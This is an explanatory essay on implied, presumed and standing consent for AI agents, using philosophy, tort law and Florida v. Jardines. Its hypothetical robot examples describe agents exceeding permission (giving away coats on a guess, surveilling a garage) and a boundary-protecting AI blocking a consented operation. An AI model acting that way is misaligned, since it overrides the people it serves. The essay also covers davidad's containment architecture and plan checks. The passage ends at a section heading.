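# Implied, presumed and standing consent as permission for routine AI actions

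## Consent that is not stated at the moment of action

Consent is permission to do something that normally only the person giving it may do, such as enter their house, touch their body or spend money from their account. In the simplest case, one person asks and another answers. But much of ordinary life relies on consent that nobody states at the moment of action. Philosophers and lawyers were debating what can substitute for an explicit answer long before anyone built AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. An agent is tiresome to use if it asks before every step, but if it infers permission freely, it can justify almost any action.

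Suppose a household robot does three things in one morning without asking anyone. It accepts a parcel that the householder ordered. When a visitor faints and cuts his head, it presses a dressing to the wound while he is unconscious. Later it reorders the groceries, because last month the householder told it to buy the usual list every Thursday and spend no more than 90 euros. Few people would complain about any of these actions, but the permission has a different source in each case.

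Each action affects something that a person is entitled to control, such as a body, a home, an account or personal data. The line around such things is a boundary, an idea that also underlies a proposal in AI safety. An action that affects something inside the boundary is a crossing, and it is a welcome crossing if the boundary's owner has consented to it.

Express consent is consent that the owner gives for a particular action, in words or by a deliberate sign. A nod in answer to "shall I bring the parcel in?" would have been express consent, but the robot had no such sign. For the parcel it relied on implied consent, which is real consent that a person gives through conduct that a shared convention treats as a sign of agreement. Someone who orders goods to her home knows, as the shop and the courier do, that she is agreeing to let the goods in. For the visitor the robot relied on presumed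 consent, which means treating a person as consenting because he has not objected or would probably agree. Laws often call this deemed consent. For the groceries it relied on standing consent, which a person gives expressly, once and in advance, for a class of later actions. The householder gave hers four weeks ago, before anyone knew the details of the purchases.

Usage elsewhere is less consistent. In *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law*, the tort scholar Kenneth Simons (2026) argues that unqualified "implied consent" is too vague to be useful. He treats presumed consent as a separate category that applies only if the actor has no reason to believe the other person would have refused if asked. His objection is weaker if implied consent covers only conduct that signals agreement by convention, because that excludes the unconscious visitor, who gave no sign. The American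 Law Institute's current restatement of the law on intentional torts also has separate headings for actual consent, apparent and presumed consent, and the emergency doctrine, according to the contents listed in The ALI Adviser's *Torts*.

### What consent changes

The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, uses the example of a mug. Other people may not take your mug without permission, but if you tell a flatmate that she can borrow it, she does you no wrong by taking it, although the physical act is the same. Tom Dougherty, in *Consent*, describes this effect as a release from a duty. Consent also affects bystanders. They have some reason to help you get the mug back if someone takes it without permission, and your consent removes that reason.

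A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as giving another person a special right to act in an area where normally only the consenter is free to act, and taking on an obligation not to interfere when the other person uses that right. His later entry "Consent" (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, sets out five kinds of requirements for consent to have this effect: the person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent and act voluntarily, and the content must be acceptable, which rules out agreeing to become a slave.

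An act can also be permissible for reasons other than consent. Bolinger allows that you might rightly take the mug without asking if a life depended on it and the owner would hardly be inconvenienced. Courts have sometimes described such cases as "constructive consent", even where the person objected. Kenneth Simons would drop that category. He argues that if a defendant should escape liability despite an objection, the court should name the real ground, such as necessity or self-defence. His advice is sound for robots too. A robot that breaks a neighbour's window to let out smoke may be justified, but the neighbour has not consented, and a record that says otherwise hides the fact that someone should probably pay for the damage.

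### A state of mind, an act, or both

Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, sorts the answers into a Mental View, on which consent lies entirely in a person's will, and a Behavioral View, on which it requires some outward behaviour. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, defend the Mental View. They accept that a promise must reach the other party to count as a promise, but hold that consent is just an attitude and can exist without anyone being told. This view appeals to autonomy. If consent exists to leave a person in charge of her own boundaries, her decision should be enough, and words or nods only give others evidence of it.

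Dougherty holds that all consent requires public behaviour, and that high-stakes consent also requires communication. The first requirement is easy to meet, as a case that Alexander and colleagues raised against him shows. Jane wants Jim at her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken instead tells Jim that he is not welcome, but Jim comes anyway. Dougherty replies that Jane did express her decision publicly, to Ken, and that low-stakes consent need not reach the person it benefits. He doubts that more such cases will settle anything, because philosophers report opposite intuitions about the same story.

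Bolinger instead starts from what people need consent for. Arnold wants an elective operation, and Beth, a surgeon, is willing to do it but anxious not to wrong him. If consent requires a particular state of mind, nothing Arnold does can assure her that she has permission, since he could sign the form and say "please go ahead" without being in that state. Beth might then reasonably decline, and Arnold would lose the operation he wanted. So consent has to be something others can observe. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent is sufficient for it, even when the intention is missing, unless the person cancels the message or the recipient's best evidence undermines it.

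This rule would be dangerous if any behaviour could count as communicating consent, so Bolinger limits it with two tests. Under the publicity test, people in the relevant community must generally know that the behaviour communicates consent. Under the burdens test, everyone must generally be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden. These tests still allow some unintended consent. If Adele wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand in the way that signals a bid, Bolinger holds that she has consented, unless the auctioneer can see that she does not know the custom. Simmons, by contrast, holds that a person can consent insincerely but never unintentionally.

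These differences are easy to see when a householder says nothing while the robot clears old coats out of the hall cupboard for a charity.

| | Nobody asked her; she is glad | The robot asked for objections; she agrees | The robot asked for objections; she minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent is a state of mind | Consent | Consent | No consent, though the mistake may be blameless |
| Consent needs the attitude and its communication | No consent | Consent, if silence communicates it here | No consent |
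| Communication is enough | Open: depends on the account of sincere consent | Consent, if silence passes the publicity and burdens tests | Consent, on the same condition and if nothing suggests that she minds |

Whichever theory is right, an AI agent can only observe behaviour, so the theories differ in practice mostly over who is responsible for a mistake. In Bolinger's example, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form apparently signed by the patient and says he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed nor agreed. The doctor is blameless if she operates, but she still wrongs the patient and owes compensation, because the patient did nothing to cause the error. The same applies to a robot that gives the coats away because its records suggest that the householder rarely keeps old clothes. Its prediction may be a good one, but if it is wrong, the householder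 should not bear the loss.

### When silence is an answer

Simmons developed his account of silence while arguing against John Locke's view that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or merely travels on its highways tacitly consents to its government. Simmons thinks tacit consent is real and fairly common, but that these acts are not examples of it. In his own example, a board chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, asks for objections, and hears none. The members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye". Simmons calls this consent "tacit" because the members expressed it through silence, not because they left it unexpressed. Tacit consent is thus a form of implied consent in which the conduct is silence.

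He sets five conditions:

1. It is perfectly clear that consent is in question, and the silent person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The point at which objections close is clear to the person.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person who objects.

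He thinks the first three are enough in most circumstances. The other two deal with chairmen who require dissenters to perform a perfect back handspring, or who have them dismissed and imprisoned.

Suppose the robot posts a message on the kitchen screen on Monday saying that it will give the coats to charity at noon on Friday unless the householder says no. If she reads this, knows that one word will stop it, and lets Friday pass, she has consented. Her silence is not consent if she spends the week at her sister's house and never sees the screen. It also fails as consent if the message says the robot will clear the cupboard "soon", because she cannot tell how long she has to object, or if she must photograph and number each coat to keep them, because objecting is no longer easy. If an objection makes the robot suspend all its work, including the reminders to take her heart medicine, the consequences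 of objecting are too severe for her silence to count. Awkwardness alone does not invalidate consent. Simmons says that a board member still consents even if he is nervous about the chairman or afraid of losing a lift to the station, though he admits that the lines are not sharp.

The first condition is the hardest for a machine to check, because it concerns what the householder knows. The robot can record that it displayed a message, but it needs further reason to think she read it.

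Simmons also separates signs of consent from acts that only "imply consent", which he does not count as consent. Such an act may show that a person would have agreed if asked. It may commit her rationally to consenting, as when she lectures at length that only an idiot would refuse. Or it may bind her morally as if she had consented, as joining a baseball game may bind a player to accept the umpire's decisions. A householder who has grumbled all week about the overfull cupboard has perhaps implied consent in the first of these ways. She has given no sign of consent to the removal of the coats, because no convention makes grumbling about a cupboard an offer of its contents. Her approval would not be enough, because Simmons treats the consent that changes rights as an act rather than an attitude.

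Not everyone accepts his verdict on Locke. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which contrary evidence can rebut. *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) defends a version in which tacit consent is the absence of active dissent. Both theories are about citizens and governments, and they are much less persuasive when applied to a household robot. A state has some excuse for treating a lack of protest as agreement, because it cannot put every question to every citizen, but a robot lacks that excuse when its owner is in the next room and can be asked.

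### What a person would have agreed to

The robot might say that the householder would have agreed about the coats if it had asked. Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* gave the standard answer to this kind of claim in 1973. It criticized John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that rational people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Rawls never supposed that anyone had made such an agreement, and Dworkin thought this was the problem. He wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all," rather than a pale form of an actual one.

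He argues from a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One player proposes throwing the hand in, and another refuses because he is about to win. The player who refuses might well have accepted the rule if somebody had raised it before play, but he did not accept it, so he is not committed to it. His imagined agreement only draws attention to a different argument, that throwing the hand in is obviously fair and sensible, and that argument has to succeed on its own. The imagined agreement may not even suggest that the rule is fair if he would have accepted it only because he was desperate to play and the others insisted. He could then admit as much and count himself lucky that they never brought it up.

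Hypothetical consent is weaker still when it concerns an earlier time. Dworkin imagines that he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not justify making him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. This is a problem for an agent that learns its owner's preferences from past behaviour, because a prediction from old data describes what the owner would have agreed to when the data was collected.

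Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would consent to a transfusion if he were conscious. That fact helps to justify the transfusion even if the patient later condemns it, perhaps after a religious conversion. Dworkin says this case is different because the patient's will inclined towards the decision at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor made it, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

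Simmons's encyclopedia entry divides hypothetical consent into three kinds: ideal (what fully rational people would agree to), counterfactual (what real people could or would have agreed to if pressed) and dispositional (what real people would have agreed to had they been able). He thinks that only the dispositional kind justifies anything on the basis of consent, and that people who appeal to the other two are trying to show that an arrangement is good or acceptable, whatever anyone thinks of it.

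Simmons's wording is narrower than Dworkin's. Dworkin's reason alone would also cover a householder who is upstairs, awake, and would have said yes, since she too would lose nothing if the robot guessed correctly instead of asking. Simmons's words "had they been able" exclude her. His version seems better for an agent to follow, because the robot doesn't need to guess when the householder can answer, and if she would have said no, she loses the coats. The visitor on the hall floor cannot answer, so the robot may act on its best estimate of what he wants, and emergency medicine has rules for this situation. He still has not consented, but the robot has a good reason to treat him as if he had.

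### Whose consent it is

So far the householder has mostly been both the person the robot works for and the person whose belongings it handles, but these roles are separate. The person or organization an AI system acts for is its principal, and authorization is what a principal allows an agent to do on the principal's behalf. Authorization does not by itself supply anyone else's consent. The two words overlap in ordinary English, and Simmons himself describes consent as authorizing another person's actions. The distinction is still needed because, on his definition, consent gives a right to act where only the consenter is normally free to act. The householder can let a robot spend her own money, but she cannot give it a right to rummage in her neighbour's shed, because she has no such right herself.

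The householder's instruction to buy the groceries both authorized the robot to shop for her and gave her consent to the use of her account. When one instruction gives both permissions, it is easy to forget that they are separate. If the courier leaves a parcel for the neighbour and the householder, out of curiosity, tells the robot to open it, the robot has her authorization but not the neighbour's consent. Similarly, her instruction to "look after my guests" authorizes the robot to attend to the visitor's head injury, but the visitor decides what treatment it may give him.

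A third party may also consent to something the principal has not allowed. The neighbour may tell the robot that it can borrow his ladder whenever it likes, while the householder has forbidden it to climb. If the robot climbs the ladder to clean the gutters, it does not wrong the neighbour, but it exceeds what the householder, its principal, allowed.

### Scope and revocation

The scope of a consent is the set of actions, purposes, places and times that it covers. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) argues that consent is behaviour that expresses a person's will about how someone else acts, and that certain evidence about how to interpret this behaviour determines the consent's scope. He bases this account on the idea that people justify their conduct to one another by pointing to consent.

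In the grocery example, the householder asked for "the usual list every Thursday" and set a limit of 90 euros. She has since booked a fortnight abroad, and the robot can see the booking in her calendar. The words of her instruction still cover this Thursday. Her intentions last month give no guidance, because she had not thought of the trip. If the matter is decided by evidence about how her words should be read, the calendar entry is a strong reason to think that the instruction never extended to filling the fridge of an empty house. Standing consent is especially prone to this problem because the longer the time between the words and the action, the more can happen that the speaker did not foresee, and the more the agent has to interpret.

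Bolinger adds that the recipient may not rely on a doubtful sign of consent when a clearer one is easy to get and a mistake would be serious and fall mostly on the person whose consent is in question. A robot acting on a standing order would hardly need to ask before buying one extra carton of milk, but it should ask before treating the order as permission to buy a new refrigerator.

Revoking consent withdraws it only from then on, so if the householder cancels the order today, last week's groceries were still bought with her consent. What counts as revoking consent depends on what consent is, which was disputed earlier. If consent is purely a state of mind, a change of heart ends it at once, even if the householder has told nobody, and the robot that shops that afternoon acts without consent. If communicated consent is enough, the permission lasts until she communicates that it has ended.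 Bolinger's demand that consent be fairly stable, and not shift undetectably, favours the second view. It also gives the householder a fair claim to a quick way to cancel that reaches the robot before it next shops.

Other people's reliance may limit how much of her consent the householder can withdraw. Simmons says that consent brings an obligation not to interfere. This fits the board members well, because once the chairman has moved the meeting, a member who changes their mind on Monday night cannot undo the move. It fits the grocery order less well, because the robot loses nothing if the householder cancels, though a shop that has already packed the order might.

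Presumed consent does not have to be withdrawn, because the person never gave it. If the visitor wakes and pushes the dressing away, his own answer replaces the robot's presumption about what he would say. The robot would then need a justification other than consent to keep pressing the dressing to his head.

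## The boundaries proposal in AI safety, and the place of consent in it

A common worry is that very capable AI systems can't be trusted until they know what people value, which nobody knows how to write down in full. The boundaries proposal requires only that an AI system never break into anyone's body, mind or home. Such a system would leave people alive and in charge of their own affairs, even if it understood little of what they wanted, and people could settle the rest later.

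Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong in 2022. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, made it part of a larger plan for safe AI, and Chris Lakin collected and explained the work of both. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes Critch's definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. Critch's examples include a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network and a national border. He does not mean just any constraint or social norm.

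Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, according to Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023). Lakin's *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* (2024) illustrates this with a bacterium. Respecting a bacterium's boundary means leaving its membrane intact, which doesn't require knowing its preferences.

Davidad wanted a rule of this kind for the first powerful AI systems. Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) describes it as the smallest part of morality that would keep people safe ("MVP" stands for "minimum viable product"). In davidad's proposal, the Open Agency Architecture, people keep a superintelligent system contained and take from it only plans for limited tasks over limited periods. Before anyone uses a plan, a check must show that it meets safety criteria, including that it does not violate human boundaries.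 The architecture relies on what davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. This holds that an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely if certain features of the world's future course, simple enough for people to understand, all stayed near zero, and that it is feasible to keep them there. Boundary violations are davidad's leading candidate for these features.

### Markov blankets and piercing

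The mathematics starts from the Markov blanket, a term from probability theory. A set of variables is a Markov blanket around a person if, once you know the state of those variables, learning more about the outside world does not improve your predictions about the inside. In symbols:

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

Suppose a householder is sitting at her kitchen table, and her skin and senses are the blanket. If you know exactly what light, sound and pressure are reaching her, knowing that a dog is barking two streets away doesn't tell you more about her, because the barking can affect her only through her ears. Lakin proposes measuring violations by how much information gets in without passing through the blanket. He suggests that information leaking out might also matter, as a measure of lost privacy. Not everyone agrees that boundaries are Markov blankets. Lakin lists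 a 2023 post by Abram Demski titled *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, though the title goes on to make an exception for "non-causal" blankets.

In the comments on *Agent membranes and formalizing safety*, Davidad explained more exactly what it means to pierce a boundary. His boundaries divide up a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what, rather than physical space. He compares two models that divide the world in the same way. In the simpler model, the outside world can affect the person only through the usual channels, such as the senses. The other model may include any causal link across the boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the simpler model predict worse, relative to the other model, than it would have without the action.

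To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the simpler model wrongly predicts the householder's next move 10 times in 100, and the other model 9 times. A robot then releases an odourless sedative into the kitchen. The simpler model's errors rise to 60 in 100 because it has no link from the gas to her brain, while the other model, which has one, makes 12. The gap has grown from 1 error per 100 to 48, so the robot has pierced her boundary. If an upsetting phone call had made her behave erratically instead, both models might have done worse, but the gap would have stayed small because the news would have reached her through her hearing, which both models include.

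This test does not depend on what the householder wants, so it appeals to people who doubt that a machine can learn human values. But for the same reason, it gives the same result for a stabbing and a surgical operation.

### The surgeon and the missing protocols

Davidad himself raised this problem in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), using the example of a patient who consents to let a surgeon cut out a cancerous tumour. Because the blade pierces her skin, an AI system that protects boundaries but has no concept of consent would block it, and neither she nor the surgeon could stop the system.

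The problem could be severe in an AI designed to minimize boundary violations. In 2022 davidad described a "night watchman", an AI that would guarantee everyone a basic level of security and do nothing else. Its score would be the lowest of all citizens' scores, each based on how far that citizen's boundaries were violated and how far they fell short of basic access to natural resources. A score of zero would mean no violation and no shortfall. The worst-affected citizen would therefore determine the overall score, and on a peaceful day that could be a patient in surgery. The watchman would then have its strongest reason to interfere in a hospital. Lakin reports this design in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, but disagrees with having an AI minimize violations in this way and promises an alternative.

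Davidad had already accepted that his plan probably could not save people from cancer, since the disease develops inside the blanket, though he thought it could protect them from violence and pandemics. Failing to prevent cancer is a reasonable limit for a minimal safety rule, but a rule that also stops doctors from treating it is much worse. Such a rule would also defeat one of his own purposes, because blocking an operation that the patient has chosen disrespects her autonomy. He told Lakin that he wanted boundaries to formalize rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation.

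He answers by distinguishing boundaries from "boundary protocols", an idea he attributes to Critch. A boundary marks what others must not break into, while a protocol would specify how they may properly cross it. As Lakin roughly summarizes it, Critch hopes that an AI system could find and follow the right protocol, and that all its cooperation with other agents would then be safe. Davidad told Lakin that this would be "strictly superior" to his own version if it worked, but that he did not see how to fill in the mathematical details. He credited Critch with the mathematics of plain boundaries and hoped Critch could supply some of the missing details.

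Lakin noted in *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) that Critch had not yet written about the protocols online. A commenter on that post asked how the theory would handle persuading someone to accept a vaccine, eating a host's food at a dinner party, or visiting a country as a tourist, and wondered whether intent, the degree of harm or a feeling of safety made the difference. Consent is a better candidate, because a well-meaning and harmless dinner guest is still an intruder if nobody invited him. Another participant described membranes as filters that their owners configure, and warned that damage or manipulation can lead an owner to let harmful things in. A protocol would therefore need a way to recognize consent that came from manipulation.

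The details still seem to be missing. In late August 2026, Lakin's list of posts on the subject included no posts from 2026 and none whose title mentioned protocols. Nearly all the posts were from 2022 to 2024, and the only one from 2025 was Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, posted in December. A list on one forum is weak evidence about a whole field, because researchers may publish elsewhere or use other terms. Davidad's larger plan also had about £50 million from the British government for three years, according to a note accompanying his conversation with Lakin, so related work may have continued under that plan.

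The proposal's main advantage was that the AI would not have to learn what people want. Whether it keeps that advantage once consent is added depends on what consent is. If consent is a state of mind, as Alexander, Hurd and Westen hold, the protector has to work out the patient's attitude before letting the surgeon proceed. If consent is something the patient communicates, as Bolinger holds, the protector can look for an observable sign, such as a signature or a spoken yes. But it would still have to know which signs count as consent in her community, and a Markov blanket contains no information about that.

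### Gifts, trades and advertisements

Davidad gave his account of piercing in reply to a commenter who asked about seven cases. Several of the cases involve offers, where a person's acceptance matters most.

One case was giving someone food that they would have bought anyway. Davidad thought this was probably not a violation, as long as the food was within the normal range and the person had "the typical amount of control" over whether to accept it. On this view, a robot may leave a free loaf on a householder's doorstep without any sign of agreement, because she can ignore it, but may not force her to eat it. This condition about control resembles Simmons's requirement that objecting be reasonably easy, but it omits his requirement that the person know her consent is in question. Meeting it can therefore show that someone was free to refuse an offer, but not that she agreed to anything.

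The word "typical" causes a further problem, because a test that detects departures from how people are expected to live may miss a wrong that has become normal. If most online shops start adding extra goods to customers' baskets and hiding the button that removes them, the typical amount of control falls. A shopping agent that does the same then leaves its owner with as much control as anyone else has. Davidad's answer about imprisonment is similar. He said that enclosing an occupied house in concrete would probably pierce the occupant's boundary, because people can normally walk to a nearby street and the model predicts that they can. If the person was already effectively imprisoned, more concrete would add no prediction error.

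Another case was offering someone a bad trade, knowing that they would accept because of an advertisement they had just seen. Davidad said this was definitely not a violation, because the person making the offer had not corrupted the tendencies he was exploiting. Avoiding a boundary violation is thus a much weaker requirement than those philosophers set for consent. Simmons requires the person consenting to know the crucial facts, so a buyer who does not know that the goods are faulty may not have validly consented, even though nobody pierced her boundary.

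He was less sure about a trader who shows the advertisement himself. If the advertisement affects people much as ordinary human persuasion does, it does not violate the boundary, but a stimulus of unprecedented power would. He admitted that existing advertising is already "pretty bad" and called this a weak point of the concept. As one remedy, he suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, with human-level AI supervisors rejecting any action that amounted to a meaningful message. He also suggested a test for deception, which would require a model of what people believe. A commenter replied that a ban was probably not realistic, because companies and countries were already using such systems against each other. A complete ban would also prevent the AI from asking for permission, so it would have to infer consent even where it could now ask.

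### The objection that consent does all the work

Davidad's other answers show how much harm his boundaries would allow. In his view, destroying all of someone's food sources is almost surely not a violation, and withholding a cure from a dying person definitely isn't. He therefore thought an AI system would also need a few positive goals, such as providing food and clean water. Another commenter described a subtler harm that would leave the victim's boundary intact. Someone who hated a man called Steve could create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, without ever letting him know.

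One participant suggested that the boundaries might be widened to include property rights, which would make destroying a person's food a violation. The commenter who had raised the case pointed out that the food usually belongs to a farmer, so the boundary of the person who would eat it would have to extend even further.

Another commenter in the thread argued that widening boundaries would defeat the scheme. The commenter suspected that, for any given definition, it would be fairly easy to find ways to torture or destroy a person without piercing the membrane, or else to show that the definition was unworkable once other people had similar membranes. The commenter's example of an absurdly wide membrane was "my entire state", meaning an American state. Such membranes would constantly overlap, and other people would have to pierce them all the time. The framework would then reduce to "some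 kind of 'implied consent' framework", and the membrane itself would add nothing. The commenter concluded that no reasonably precise definition could be analytically useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety.

A participant who replied took "state" to mean all the information that makes up a person, and did not think this was obviously absurd. The objector explained the misunderstanding and agreed that nobody had shown this other definition to be absurd. The participant also pointed out that the objection made a claim about every possible membrane without proving it, and suggested that overlapping membranes might be manageable if the theory gave weights to many possible boundaries instead of choosing one. On this view, the real task is to infer from a living being its implied rules about acceptable interactions, similar to an immune system's rules about what may enter the body. The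 participant thereby concedes a good deal to the objector, since such implied rules are close to implied consent.

The objection is weaker against davidad's definition, because ordinary speech and gifts that people can refuse do not cross boundaries as he defines them. But it applies to an AI agent that works with people's homes, accounts and data. Other people cross the boundaries around these many times a day, and whether that is wrong usually depends on whether they have permission.

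Boundaries help determine whose consent is needed. Suppose a robot wants to paint a householder's shed green, and the man next door hates green. The robot needs the householder's permission but not the neighbour's, because the shed is on her side of the boundary. Without boundaries, it would be unclear whose consent to seek, and either everyone who disliked the colour would have a veto or nobody would. Whoever wants to cross the boundary must also show that they have consent. However, a theory of boundaries without a theory of consent leaves most everyday cases undecided.

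Such a theory also needs a source for the boundaries. A commenter called miyazono, responding to Lakin and davidad, observed that property rights and the sovereignty of communities depend on culture, local law and custom, and so vary widely. Developers could build AI systems to respect the boundaries that the law already protects. This is more practical than finding a garden's edge in a causal model, but it brings in the social norms that Critch wanted to keep separate.

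### Consent as a record

Writing consent as a record with six fields is one way to show what a boundary protocol would need. The record is an illustration, not a published formalism.

1. Who consents
2. To whom
3. To which crossing
4. For what purpose
5. Until when
6. How the person can revoke it

In the surgery example, the patient consents to the surgeon and her team making an incision in the abdomen to remove the tumour during Tuesday's operation. The patient can revoke this consent by saying so before the anaesthetic takes effect. When an action would pierce someone's boundary, the protector looks for a matching record of consent and intervenes if there is none. It would let the operation go ahead, but it would stop a surgeon who also tried to take a kidney, or a stranger who picked up the scalpel, because the record covers neither.

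Everyday consent is rarely this complete. For example, a courier company's delivery robot might rely on a different kind of consent on each of three visits to the householder. On Monday it leaves a lamp she ordered on the front step, relying on implied consent. On Wednesday she is out and doesn't answer the robot's message, and rain is blowing onto the step. The robot opens her unlocked porch door and puts the parcel inside, relying on presumed consent. That evening she changes her delivery settings to have the company leave all her parcels in the shed. On Friday the robot leaves a parcel there, relying on this standing consent.

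| Field | Implied: parcel on the step | Presumed: parcel in the porch | Standing: parcels in the shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | The householder, by ordering | Blank: nobody has consented | The householder, in her settings |
| To whom | Blank: she dealt with the shop, and custom includes its courier | Blank | The courier company |
| Which crossing | Blank: custom allows a short visit to the step | Blank: the robot guesses that she would allow it to open the door | Leaving any parcel in the shed, with the particular parcels unknown |
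| What purpose | Delivering the lamp | Blank: the robot guesses that she wants the parcel kept dry | Delivering parcels |
| Until when | Blank: custom ends the permission with the delivery | Blank | Blank, unless she sets a date |
| How revoked | Blank: she could cancel the order | Blank: there is no consent to revoke, though she can object | By changing the setting |

The courier company, as the robot's principal, has authorized all three deliveries, but its authorization fills none of the blanks.

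The robot may have acted sensibly on Wednesday, but it should leave the first field of its log blank and record the reason for its guess. Otherwise, if her cat escapes through the opened door, anyone reading the log is likely to think she had agreed to the risk.

Friday's record has the fewest blanks, but like the grocery order, it can go out of date. In six months the householder may have let a lodger sleep in the shed, and her setting would not reflect that.

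Few people would object to Monday's delivery, even though its record has more blanks than Friday's, because custom supplies the missing terms. The robot therefore needs to know the local custom, including how far a visitor may go, for what purpose and for how long. Courts have had to spell out some of those terms for the walk to a front door.

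## Deliveries and the unspoken permission to approach a front door

Nearly everyone knows how to behave on a stranger's front path, though few could write down the rules. The US Supreme Court stated them carefully in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), a criminal case about a police dog.

### A police dog on the porch

In 2006 Detective William Pedraja of the Miami-Dade police received an unverified tip that Joelis Jardines was growing marijuana at home. A month later he watched the house for 15 minutes, but he saw no activity and the blinds were drawn. He then walked up to the house with Detective Douglas Bartelt, who had a drug-sniffing dog on a six-foot leash. As they neared the porch, the dog caught a scent and began pacing back and forth to find its source. It then sat at the base of the front door, which was its trained signal that the smell was strongest there. Pedraja used this to get a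 warrant, and the search turned up marijuana plants.

Jardines asked the trial court to exclude the plants from evidence. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects homes against unreasonable searches by the government, so the case depended on whether the visit to the porch was a search. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that it was. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, treated the porch as part of the home, so the detectives had gathered information inside a protected place. The remaining question was whether Jardines had given them permission, even implicitly, to be there.

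Scalia accepted that a homeowner can give this permission without saying anything. He quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1922 that a licence, meaning permission to be on someone else's land, "may be implied from the habits of the country." The customary licence lets a visitor come up the front path, knock promptly, wait briefly for an answer and then leave unless invited to stay. Scalia remarked that Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters follow these rules without detailed knowledge of the law. Police officers without a warrant may do the same, because any private citizen may.

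The majority objected to the detectives' purpose. It held that a licence is limited to a specific purpose as well as a particular area, and that custom does not invite anyone to the door to conduct a search. Similarly, if a driver lets an officer check the trunk because of a tip that it contains a body, the officer may not rummage through it for drugs. The Court did not need to know Bartelt's private thoughts, because anyone watching the dog work could see that he had come to search.

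Justice Samuel Alito noted in his dissent that the detective and the dog had kept to the driveway and the paved path, come at a reasonable hour, and stayed only a minute or two. He could find no decision in the common-law world that made a visitor a trespasser for bringing a leashed dog, although people had tracked criminals with dogs for centuries. He cited a Scottish law of 1318 that protected tracking dogs at work. He also thought the majority's test would forbid too much, because police officers who knock on a door to question a suspect also come for evidence, and everyone agreed that they may do so.

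Alito is right that purpose is hard to apply as a limit, but his search of the case reports doesn't settle what homeowners have agreed to. Custom depends on what people expect of each other, and few disputes about it reach a court. Scalia has the better argument about consent. He pointed out that the dissenters themselves asked what was typical of ordinary visitors, yet never argued that strangers ordinarily explore a porch with a drug dog. Still, the convention is supposed to be easy, and nine judges split almost evenly over one short visit, so even a robot that learned it perfectly would meet cases it doesn't settle.

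### The limits of the licence, and how to end it

The two sides agreed on much more than they disputed. According to Alito, a visitor must keep to the usual path, may not wander through the garden or into the backyard, and may not settle down on the porch. He also said that a visitor may not come in the middle of the night without an express invitation, a limit that Scalia endorsed. Not every visitor has to knock. Alito's examples of lawful callers include mail carriers and couriers who leave things without trying to speak to anyone, and Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority, also mentioned people who drop off mail or campaign flyers.

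A courier's robot can follow most of these terms. It may carry the householder's lamp up the path in the afternoon, set it down and leave. It may not cross the flower bed to save twenty seconds, deliver at 3 a.m. because the roads are empty, or wait on the porch between jobs. If it also uses the visit to count the bicycles in the open garage for an insurance company, it exceeds the permission to approach the door, as the detectives did.

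A courier can cite the homeowner's order as implied consent, but a door-to-door seller has a weaker claim. The Supreme Court's licence covers "solicitors, hawkers and peddlers of all kinds", including those the homeowner would rather not see, and she has done nothing to invite them beyond owning a house with a front door. This is closer to an opt-out default, which applies to a person unless she refuses it. It is tolerable because a knock disturbs her only slightly and refusing is easy.

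A householder can refuse a visitor in advance with a sign or on the spot by telling the visitor to leave. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar who writes about computer crime, gives examples of both in his account of physical trespass in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). A customer must leave a shop if the owner says so, even if the shop is open to the public. An Ohio court found that a man trespassed by entering part of a store marked "Employees Only", because the sign had put him on notice. The same reasoning applies to keys. In a 1968 Oregon case, an employee had a key to his employer's home so that he could feed the pets, and he trespassed when he used it to go in for another reason.

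Signs need some interpretation. A "No hawkers" notice on the gate does not apply to the courier with the householder's lamp, because her order for it shows more specifically what she wants. A notice that reads "Dog loose, leave parcels at number 12" changes the place of delivery and leaves the rest of the permission intact.

A spoken refusal has legal force in Britain as well. Since 6 April 2025, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has made it always an unfair practice for a business to ignore a consumer's request to leave her home or not to return, except so far as the visit is justified to enforce a contract. The rule doesn't mention machines, but the duty falls on the trader, so a company could hardly excuse itself by saying that its robot couldn't hear the request.

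### Why a parcel on the step does not make a buyer

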